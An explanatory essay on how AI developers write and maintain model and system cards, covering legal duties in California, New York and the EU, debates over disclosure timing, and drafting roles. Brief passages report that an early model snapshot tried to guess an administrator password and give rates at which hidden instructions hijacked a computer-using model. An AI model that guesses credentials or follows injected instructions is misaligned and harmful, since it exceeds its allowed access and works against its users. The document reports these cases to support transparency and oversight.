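# How AI developers produce and maintain model documentation

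## What model documentation is and who uses it

Model documentation is any document in which an AI developer describes a model, its testing, its limits and its risks. The best-known kinds are the model card and the system card. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually publish one or the other when they release a new model, and often add more documents later.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program does its task well. A release makes the model available to people outside the company, often through an app or an interface for other companies' software (an API). If the model is open-weight, they can download the weights.

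Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training and may test several of them. Readers therefore need to know which snapshot produced a test result to understand what it shows about the released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.8 states that results come from the final snapshot, with its safeguards in place, unless the text specifies otherwise.

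An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its public Transparency Hub website that it gave 61 forbidden requests, such as requests to write malware, to the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. Staff ran each request ten times, and the model refused in 84.3% of the runs. This figure depends on the test conditions, which left out the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products.

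Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, and many of them sit outside the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers an image generator, lists a filter on the user's messages, lists of blocked terms, and a second filter that can stop a finished image before the user sees it. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two products. Anthropic offers a single set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers both, and each section has to specify which one the testers used.

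### The model card proposal of 2019

The usual starting point for this kind of document is *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper written mostly by Google researchers. It proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. Electronics makers already supplied datasheets showing how a component performed under different test conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent, and people often discovered a model's faults only after it was in use. The paper's main example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

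Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections for a card, each with its own purpose:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type it is, and where to send questions. A reader can use this to match a known bug to the right version, or to spot a possible conflict of interest.
- Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. The model for this section was the warning label on food and toys.
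- Factors: the things that may change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera that took a picture, or the lighting. The developer also explains why it reports on some factors and not others.
- Metrics: which measures of performance the developer chose and why, with any cut-off values and the method for estimating uncertainty.
- Evaluation data: which datasets the developer used for testing, why it chose them and how it prepared them.
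- Training data: ideally the same detail again. Where the data is confidential, the card should give at least its basic distribution across groups.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: any sensitive data, any bearing on health or safety, the harms that the developer foresaw and what it did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as a group that was missing from the test data.

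The authors did not intend the list to be exhaustive, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

Breaking down results by group was the core of the proposal, and the paper's two sample cards show why. One covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. Results by age and gender showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups. Its overall error rates of 4% to 14% look acceptable for a light-hearted use, but they hide this difference. The other card covers a classifier for toxic comments from the company Jigsaw. Its first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did considerably better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that a developer should update the card with each new version of the model.

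"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. The paper says that standards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, so it recommends other checks alongside the card, such as third-party audits.

### From model card to system card

Both sample models did one narrow job. A card built around a single model fits less well when the model is one part of a larger product, and Meta gave this as its reason for creating a new kind of document. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (23 February 2022) introduced a pilot system card for the Instagram feed, where several models work together to rank unseen posts from accounts a person follows by how likely the person is to be interested. Meta pointed out that the same image classifier might help remove harmful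 posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone would leave out much of what mattered. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data.

A similar document from OpenAI began as a risk analysis for DALL·E 2, an earlier image generator that the company opened in preview in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the research paper behind DALL·E 2, argues that the risks of such a model depend on its deployment: the training data, the guardrails, the setting and who has access. The paper refers readers to a separate document by Mishkin and co-authors for an analysis of those risks. OpenAI first called that document "Risks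 and Limitations", but by October 2023 it linked to it in the DALL·E 3 card as a system card.

OpenAI (2023) set the form for language models in March 2023, when it included what it called an "extensive system card" in its technical report on GPT-4. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI credits the model card paper, Meta's system card and its own DALL·E 2 document. In the same footnote, it uses "system" differently from Meta, which meant several models and other technologies working together in a product. OpenAI meant a model together with the measures around it, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Most system cards for language models now follow OpenAI's meaning.

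The GPT-4 card also shows how far model documentation had moved from its earlier focus on error rates by group. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, and the card discusses twelve areas of risk, from false statements to weapons proliferation. It compares an early version of the model with the launch version to show what the safeguards changed.

Model cards grew longer as they covered more. The GPT-4 card is about 30 pages long before its references. The contents of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, list sections past page 240. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the website LessWrong from a month later, discusses a 319-page card, parts of which the reviewer skipped. Google DeepMind has kept closer to the older form. It calls its cards "simple, structured overviews" on its index page, *Model cards*, and puts much of the detail in other documents.

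### What each document covers and when it appears

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model: its intended uses, test results and known limits | Usually at release, sometimes with later updates |
| System card | A model with its safeguards, its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it | Usually at a major release |
| Risk report | The overall risk from all of a developer's models | On its own schedule |
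| Addendum | What is new in a later version or feature | When that version or feature comes out |
| Online hub | Links to the other documents, sometimes with short summaries | Always online, with additions over time |

System cards and risk reports are the hardest documents to tell apart by title. Section 2.1.1 of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card explains how Anthropic distinguishes them. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, discussing that model and whether and how it changes the most recent risk assessment. Its risk reports cover all of its models at the time of publication and explain how the models' capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the company's precautions relate to one another. A new model does not necessarily lead to a new risk report, but Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk requires the company to publish an analysis of a new model's risks if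 the model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed.

A reader may need both a model's card and the developer's risk report. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways, from "very low" to "low". The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, published soon afterwards, repeats the new estimate and refers readers to the report for the reasons.

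Google DeepMind divides the material differently. For Gemini 3 Pro, it put its assessment of severe risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is separate from the model card but covers only that model. It also publishes technical reports, which it recommends to readers who want more detail and compares to academic papers in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

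An addendum extends an existing card and makes sense only when read with it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum*, for example, covers only the additional risks of adding image generation to GPT-4o. This saves the developer from writing a whole new card, but readers have to consult two documents. Hub pages that collect a developer's documentation make this somewhat easier. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda and a model card together, including an addendum that documents GPT-6.1 Terra by reference to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's hub also summarises each model in plain language, with section numbers that point to the full card.

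People use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, so a document's contents are a better guide to its type than its title. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" on its site for software developers, and outside reviewers sometimes call Google's model cards system cards.

### Who reads the documents

Developers who build products on a model want to know whether it will work for their purpose and where it will fail. Google DeepMind names these developers as the readers of its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) and promises them "essential, summarized information".

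Researchers ask whether anyone outside the company can check the results. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined this in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and compared the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with documents from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depend on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The centre found similar practices across the industry.

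A regulator is more likely to ask what risks the developer knew about and what it did to reduce them, and laws in some places now require developers to publish some of this information. NTIA, a US government agency, collected public comments on AI accountability. Its *AI System Disclosures* (2024) cites the software organisation Mozilla's view that cards can give regulators "a starting point in their investigations", and notes that developers might share some sensitive information with governments but not with the public.

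Journalists tend to check whether a company has published the documentation it promised. In April 2025, a reporter found no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a spokesperson replied on 2 April that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the card.

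The company's own staff also use the documents, or at least the material that goes into them, to judge whether a new model changes the company's view of the risk. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on a model and collect comments from colleagues. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decides how the model affects the latest risk report. According to Meta, Instagram's earlier model cards were mainly meant to give its own teams a set of checks to go through before launch, so that they would think about unintended consequences.

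One text cannot easily serve all these people. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped to reach people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long cards, though "incredibly important", were not meeting the needs of that group or of ordinary users. Other commenters wanted the same information at several levels of detail, which is roughly what a hub with summaries provides.

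Developers follow much the same steps whichever readers they have in mind. They decide which document a release needs and when it is due. Staff collect the test results and write a draft, which colleagues or outsiders review before publication. After that, someone has to correct mistakes and update the text as the model changes, while readers judge whether the document is complete and whether its evidence supports its claims. How well a company does this work depends on what it stands to gain or lose, who does the work, and how it pays and credits them. Volunteer and commercial software projects face many of the same tasks with their own manuals, so their experience is a useful comparison.

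## Deciding which document a release needs and when

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the release needs a document, whether it needs a full card or only an addendum, and whether the document must appear before, with or after the model. Until August 2025, these decisions depended almost entirely on the developer's own policies and its promises to governments. The European Union's AI Act then made some documentation compulsory, and California's SB 53 followed on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, which John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares with California's and New York's in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

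Whether these laws cover a model depends mostly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, and 10²⁵ for the EU's strictest duties.

### Voluntary commitments and company policies

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art at the time. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes what each report was supposed to contain: the safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Companies could hold back results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

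Two later pledges overlap with this one. Under the G7's voluntary code of conduct of October 2023, companies should report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of "advanced AI systems" and on appropriate and inappropriate uses. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to be open about how they conduct their safety assessments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share the withheld details with their home governments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk. None of the three pledges sets a deadline for reporting on a new model or carries a penalty.

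Company policies are more specific, but companies can change them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card for each major release. If a significantly more capable model needs its own risk analysis between reports, that analysis is due at release or, for a model used only inside the company, within 30 days of Anthropic finding that it is needed.

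OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version applies to all frontier models (the industry's term for the most advanced models) that OpenAI plans to release. It applies to an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The framework's coverage therefore depends largely on which models OpenAI itself considers frontier models.

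### Two disputes in April 2025

The first dispute was over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in late March 2025 without a model card. According to Nolan and Kahn, a Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, but did not say whether British or US government testing institutes had examined it.

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The company described the model as a "preview" and said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version. It also said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

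The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. People could already use the preview through two Google products, and Google was offering the model widely to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, saw two possible explanations for why the card was thin and came three weeks after people began using the model. Google might not have finished its safety tests before launch, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

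OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a safety report for it. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". It said that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did better on many benchmarks, and it named o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days later with a safety report. But OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 was still below that limit.

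OpenAI had a reasonable case under the wording of the White House pledge, which covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. The G7 passage has no such restriction. The more practical objection is that a model weaker than the company's best can still be stronger than the last comparable model the company documented.

Google DeepMind has since documented models of this kind in its cards for individual models, and OpenAI has done so in addenda such as the one for GPT-6.1 Terra.

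### What California and New York require

SB 53 turned part of these voluntary promises into law. According to a California State Senate press release, the purpose was to have all companies compete on the same terms.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so giving outside testers access to a model does not trigger the requirement. A public preview like Google's would trigger it if the model was above the threshold.

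All frontier developers must give the same basic facts:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also describe how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its own published safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human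 oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

These requirements cover much less than a typical system card. The report need not include benchmark scores, error rates by group or anything about the training data, although a separate California law covers training data. A company that already publishes a system card can comply by including the listed items in it. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

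California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they do not face this fine for omitting it.

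SB 53's compute threshold leaves out more models than lawmakers may have expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training, which California also counts. SB 53 would then not have required a transparency report for most of these models, and they had cards because of Anthropic's own policy.

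The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports this view, and also that Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish also said that companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. As a result, if a model appears without a card, readers usually cannot tell whether the developer has broken the law or trained the model with too little computation to be covered.

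California may change the definition. Its Department of Technology must make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and must consider how easily outsiders could verify which models are covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, also treats which companies to cover as an open question.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act adds little to the model documentation a company already produces for California. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical transparency reports. Both states also set the same threshold and deadline, and both accept system cards.

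The differences are in enforcement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts with a new state office, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can consider additional publication requirements, so New York's list could grow without a new law.

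### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires documentation that goes mostly to regulators and business customers. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This training threshold is a thousandth of California's.

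Each provider must prepare technical documentation that regulators can ask to see, and information for companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must keep both up to date and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

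The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point, or of learning that it will. For a model still in training, this notice can be the first document due, well before the model card. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks.

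The Act leaves much of the detail to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code's Model Documentation Form resembles a technical data sheet. It covers the model's architecture and size, release dates, input and output types, licence, intended uses, training process and data sources, and how much computation and energy training took. It also shows who may see each item, since some are only for regulators. The company must complete the form by the time it puts the model on the market, update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions for ten years. Customers who build on the model can ask for further information and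 should normally receive it within 14 days. The code encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require it.

For models with systemic risk, signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model and how it should behave, how the company assessed and reduced the risks, and why the company considers them acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The company should give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first provides an interim version.

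The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before the change goes live. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model and its risks have not changed or a more capable replacement is less than a month away. The company publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

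Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

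### A full card or an addendum

A developer that owes a document has to decide how much of it to write afresh, and the law gives it a lot of room. California and New York require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but do not define the phrase. Instead, each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a change is substantial, and it risks a penalty if it doesn't follow its own rule. A company could set a high threshold, but readers can see what it is.

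Neither state prescribes a format, so an addendum can serve as the transparency report. The safest course is to repeat the required items in the addendum, because the laws call for a report "containing all of the following". If the restrictions on use appear only in last year's card, a reader may reasonably question whether the addendum contains them. The basic items take up less than a page.

The EU guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a provider that updates a model revises the existing form and keeps the old version on file instead of writing a new set of documents. This is close to Google's idea of one fuller report per model family. Bankston objected to that idea in 2025 because versions fine-tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. Under the EU code, such a change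 would call for an update to the Model Report if it undermined the company's reasons for accepting the risks.

An addendum makes most sense when the new version shares the old one's training and safeguards and the developer can list the differences. If new capabilities change the assessment of serious risks, the developer has to rewrite most of the old card's argument anyway. A long series of addenda also becomes hard to follow.

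### Whether to tie disclosure to release

Almost all of these duties begin when a company makes a model available to others. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that this is the wrong time for them to begin.

Greenblatt's first reason is that companies are in a great hurry to release models, and a release is already complicated. If a document can delay the release, managers will press staff to finish it on time, whatever its quality. Safety researchers will then work inefficiently to meet a deadline that has little to do with safety.

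Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk comes from models in use inside the company. By the time of a public release, staff have probably been using the model for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. A rule tied to releases may lead people to think a model is harmless until customers have it. Such a rule also makes it awkward to ask for information about a model the company never releases, even one far more capable than anything on sale.

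Greenblatt proposes requiring a report within a set period after release, such as a month, or preferably every quarter. A quarterly report could also cover an unreleased model that was considerably more capable than the public ones and had been in internal use for some time. The company could wait a few months before disclosing such a model, to avoid revealing its plans. Greenblatt decided against requiring a report before internal use begins, because this would make the rush worse and companies would resist it.

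A drawback of periodic reports, which Greenblatt accepts, is that people have to judge models released between reports by evidence about earlier ones. This is reasonable while progress is fairly steady and safety measures are strong enough for the next several months' models. If AI begins to speed up its own development, reports need to be more frequent.

There is a good case for keeping some disclosure at release. Customers start building on a model the day it comes out, so they need to know its limits then. A missing card is also easy to notice at release. Reporters asked Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro's within about a week, whereas a one-month grace period would have allowed Google's three-week delay. A company also has a strong reason to finish a document it needs before it can launch, while a quarterly report is easier to put off.

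The two cases from April 2025 give each side some support. A quarterly report on all of a company's models would have covered GPT-4.1 whether or not OpenAI considered it a frontier model. But Google took an extra three weeks and still published only six pages, which Bankston called "meager". One late card is weak evidence, but it suggests that lack of time is not the only reason for thin documentation.

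SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Besides publishing release reports, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York will have the same rule, except that its office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. These summaries address Greenblatt's concern about internal models only for officials, because both states exempt them from public records requests.

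Anthropic's current practice, which is public, comes closer to the proposal. The risk report contains the long argument, so a system card can refer to it, as the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers it an advantage that a risk report cannot block a release, since staff then have less reason to soften what they write.

The arrangement does not remove the rush, because staff still have to assess a new model against the last report before release. A lot can also change in a six-month gap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. A separate schedule does not guarantee fuller disclosure either. The nonprofit evaluator METR conducted a study, not tied to any release, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)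 notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the section relied substantially on evidence that is not public.

Publishing a short document at release and a longer one on a fixed schedule seems better than publishing only one of them. Customers need the intended uses, known limits and main test results on the first day. The argument about catastrophic risk takes longer to write and also concerns internal models, so it suits a regular report, provided the developer updates it early for a much more capable model.

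### A minor update and a major new model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans two releases in December 2026. It sells in California, New York and the EU, has signed the EU code, and follows a policy like Anthropic's.

The first release is a minor update. Training the existing model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company has used another 10²⁴ to fine-tune the tone and layout of its answers. Tests show no change in dangerous capabilities. The second release is a new model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is the most capable the company has built.

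| Source of duty | Minor update | Major new model |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A short addendum or a dated note | A full system card at release, including how the model changes the latest risk report |
| Pledges of 2023 and 2024 | Probably nothing | A public report, with no fixed date or penalty |
| California | Nothing, because the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations | A transparency report before or at release, with summaries of the risk assessments |
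| New York | Nothing | Nothing in December; the same report as California for releases from 1 January 2027 |
| EU documentation | A revised form, with the old version on file | A new form and a public summary of training content by release |
| EU systemic risk rules | No new report if the reasons for accepting the risks still hold | Notice within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or expecting to, then a Model Report by release |

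Small changes to the example can change which documents are needed. If the existing model had taken 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the update added 2 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶. The updated model would be a frontier model under California law and would need a transparency report, even though customers might hardly notice the difference. If the update instead made the model in the original example much better at finding security flaws, the total would still be below California's threshold. But the EU code would probably require a new version of the Model Report before the update went live, and the company's own policy might call for a full card.

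For the major model, the California report and the EU Model Report are due on the same day and draw on the same tests. The company needs two versions, because the AI Office expects an unredacted report, while the public California report may leave out trade secrets and security details. Staff therefore need to know which results go into each version before they start writing.

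## Collecting the results and drafting the document

Producing a system card mostly means collecting material from many people and making it consistent. Some of this material arrives long before the model is finished. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 for unwanted behaviour throughout the later stages of training, and the card draws on those tests as well as tests of the final model.

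Two job advertisements from 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, describe the work in some detail. They show what each company intends someone to do, which may differ from practice during a launch. First-hand accounts by staff seem scarce. The Opus 4.8 card comes closest to one, because in places Anthropic explains how it gathered the evidence and which tests it skipped.

### Who coordinates the work

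Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* is a job advertisement for a specialist to coordinate the dozens of people who contribute to each system card. The contributors come from teams working on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), interpretability (what happens inside the model), safeguards and capabilities, and from the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities. The specialist has to get drafts from them "without direct authority".

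The specialist owns four things for each launch. Anthropic doesn't define them, but project managers generally use the terms like this:

- The timeline sets the dates when results, drafts and comments are due.
- The contributor list shows who is responsible for which part.
- The open-threads tracker lists unresolved questions, such as a missing result or a disagreement about what a result means.
- The definition of done is the set of conditions a document must meet before it counts as finished.

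The same specialist edits the text. Researchers supply results, notes and charts, and the specialist turns them into "clear, scientific, non-marketing prose", sometimes writing whole passages. The specialist is supposed to challenge explanations that don't make sense and, when contributors disagree, find out what is true. Between launches, the job is to improve the templates, style guidance, checklists and "reusable section scaffolds", so that nobody has to start the next card from scratch.

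Anthropic also wants this person to catch terms whose meaning shifts, claims that subtly contradict each other, and discrepancies between a draft and the company's internal communications. The last check is especially valuable because outsiders can spot contradictions within a published card but have no way of knowing whether researchers were more worried in private.

Small inconsistencies still reach the published document. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card introduces "three recurring failure patterns" in the model's work and then lists four. This error is harmless, but a wrong figure in a safety result could be just as easy to miss.

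Definitions can also change between cards. Shortly before Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording concerned significant help to capable groups, such as teams with expert backing. The new wording concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. The card prints both versions side by side, and Anthropic says it believes the arguments in earlier cards work under either. If the card had included only the new wording, a reader comparing it with an earlier card could have assumed that the threshold was the same.

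The card also has to agree with risk reports and other public documents. The summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub refer to sections of the cards by number, so even renumbering a card's sections can make those references wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* describes a job with more writing and less project management. The editor is the one person responsible for a system card's narrative from start to publication (the "narrative DRI", or "directly responsible individual"). The editor finds the main line of the document, decides which details and caveats matter, and asks for more evidence where the draft needs it. The editor works with researchers, evaluators, internal and external testers, policy experts, lawyers, communications staff and a team called Safety Programs. The listed duties don't include a timeline or a tracker, so Safety Programs may handle those.

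Splitting the job between a scheduler and an editor has some merit. Near a deadline, the person responsible for the schedule wants to finish each section, while a good editor may want to go back and revise one. Anthropic's specialist has to do both. OpenAI, however, lists its editor's job under Marketing, although the team belongs to Safety Systems. That could be a problem, because a safety document needs an editor who is free to include results that make the product look worse.

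### Gathering results that can be compared

Drafters need to know which results exist. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* advertises for a manager to keep the status of every evaluation in a "single source of truth", including which evaluations are ready and which still need scores for older models. A new score is hard to interpret unless the company has run the previous model under the same conditions. Anthropic says a strong manager could "immediately reduce chaos during launches", which suggests that at least some launches have been chaotic.

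The manager also sets criteria for including an evaluation: scores on past models, comparisons with competitors and "state-of-the-art performance". Choosing tests because the model does best on them would be a poor approach for a safety document. But the advertisement covers marketing materials as well as research results, so the last criterion may apply mainly to marketing.

The Opus 4.8 card includes unflattering results. In one test, Anthropic measured how often hidden instructions could hijack the model while it operated a computer. When the model reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.14% of the time, compared with 0.46% for Opus 4.7. Safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 5.11%.

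A result "with safeguards" is useful to customers only if the company releases the model with the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* assigns another manager to document how staff have configured the filters for each launch. Drafters could use such a record to check that the tested set-up matches the released one.

They also have to match results to snapshots, because some results in the Opus 4.8 card come from earlier snapshots than the final one. To judge catastrophic risks, Anthropic looked at several snapshots, including candidates for release, and at trends during training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had access only to "an early checkpoint" (another term for a snapshot). Early users complained of a colder tone and too much hedging in snapshots that Anthropic later replaced. In one internal session, an early snapshot tried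 to guess a system's administrator password. Cutting the word "early" from any of these passages would make the card's description of the released model inaccurate.

### The structure of the Opus 4.8 card

The Opus 4.8 card has a two-page summary, eight main sections and an appendix. Anthropic does not say which team wrote which section, so the last column of this table is an inference from each section's subject, the teams in the job advertisement and the outside testers that the card names.

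| Section | Pages | Subjects | Likely contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | Training data, paid data workers, snapshots | Unclear |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 36 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risks from unintended behaviour | Frontier Red Team, Alignment, outside biology companies |
| Cyber | 6 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Frontier Red Team |
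| Safeguards and harmlessness | 17 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | Safeguards |
| Agentic safety | 12 | Misuse and hijacking of a model that carries out tasks by itself | Safeguards, outside attackers |
| Alignment assessment | 73 | Honesty, sabotage, awareness of being tested, the model's internal workings | Alignment, Interpretability, UK AI Security Institute, Andon Labs |
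| Model welfare assessment | 37 | The model's apparent preferences and its view of its situation | A team that the advertisement does not list |
| Capabilities | 44 | Coding, mathematics, search, office work, biology | Capabilities research |

The alignment assessment takes up almost a third of these pages. It combines complaints from early users, automatic monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic, a review of its behaviour in training, simulated conversations, and studies of its internal workings. Anthropic notes that some of the complaints did not match its measurements, but concludes that they do not seriously contradict the overall picture. When evidence conflicts like this, a drafter has to decide how much of the disagreement to show.

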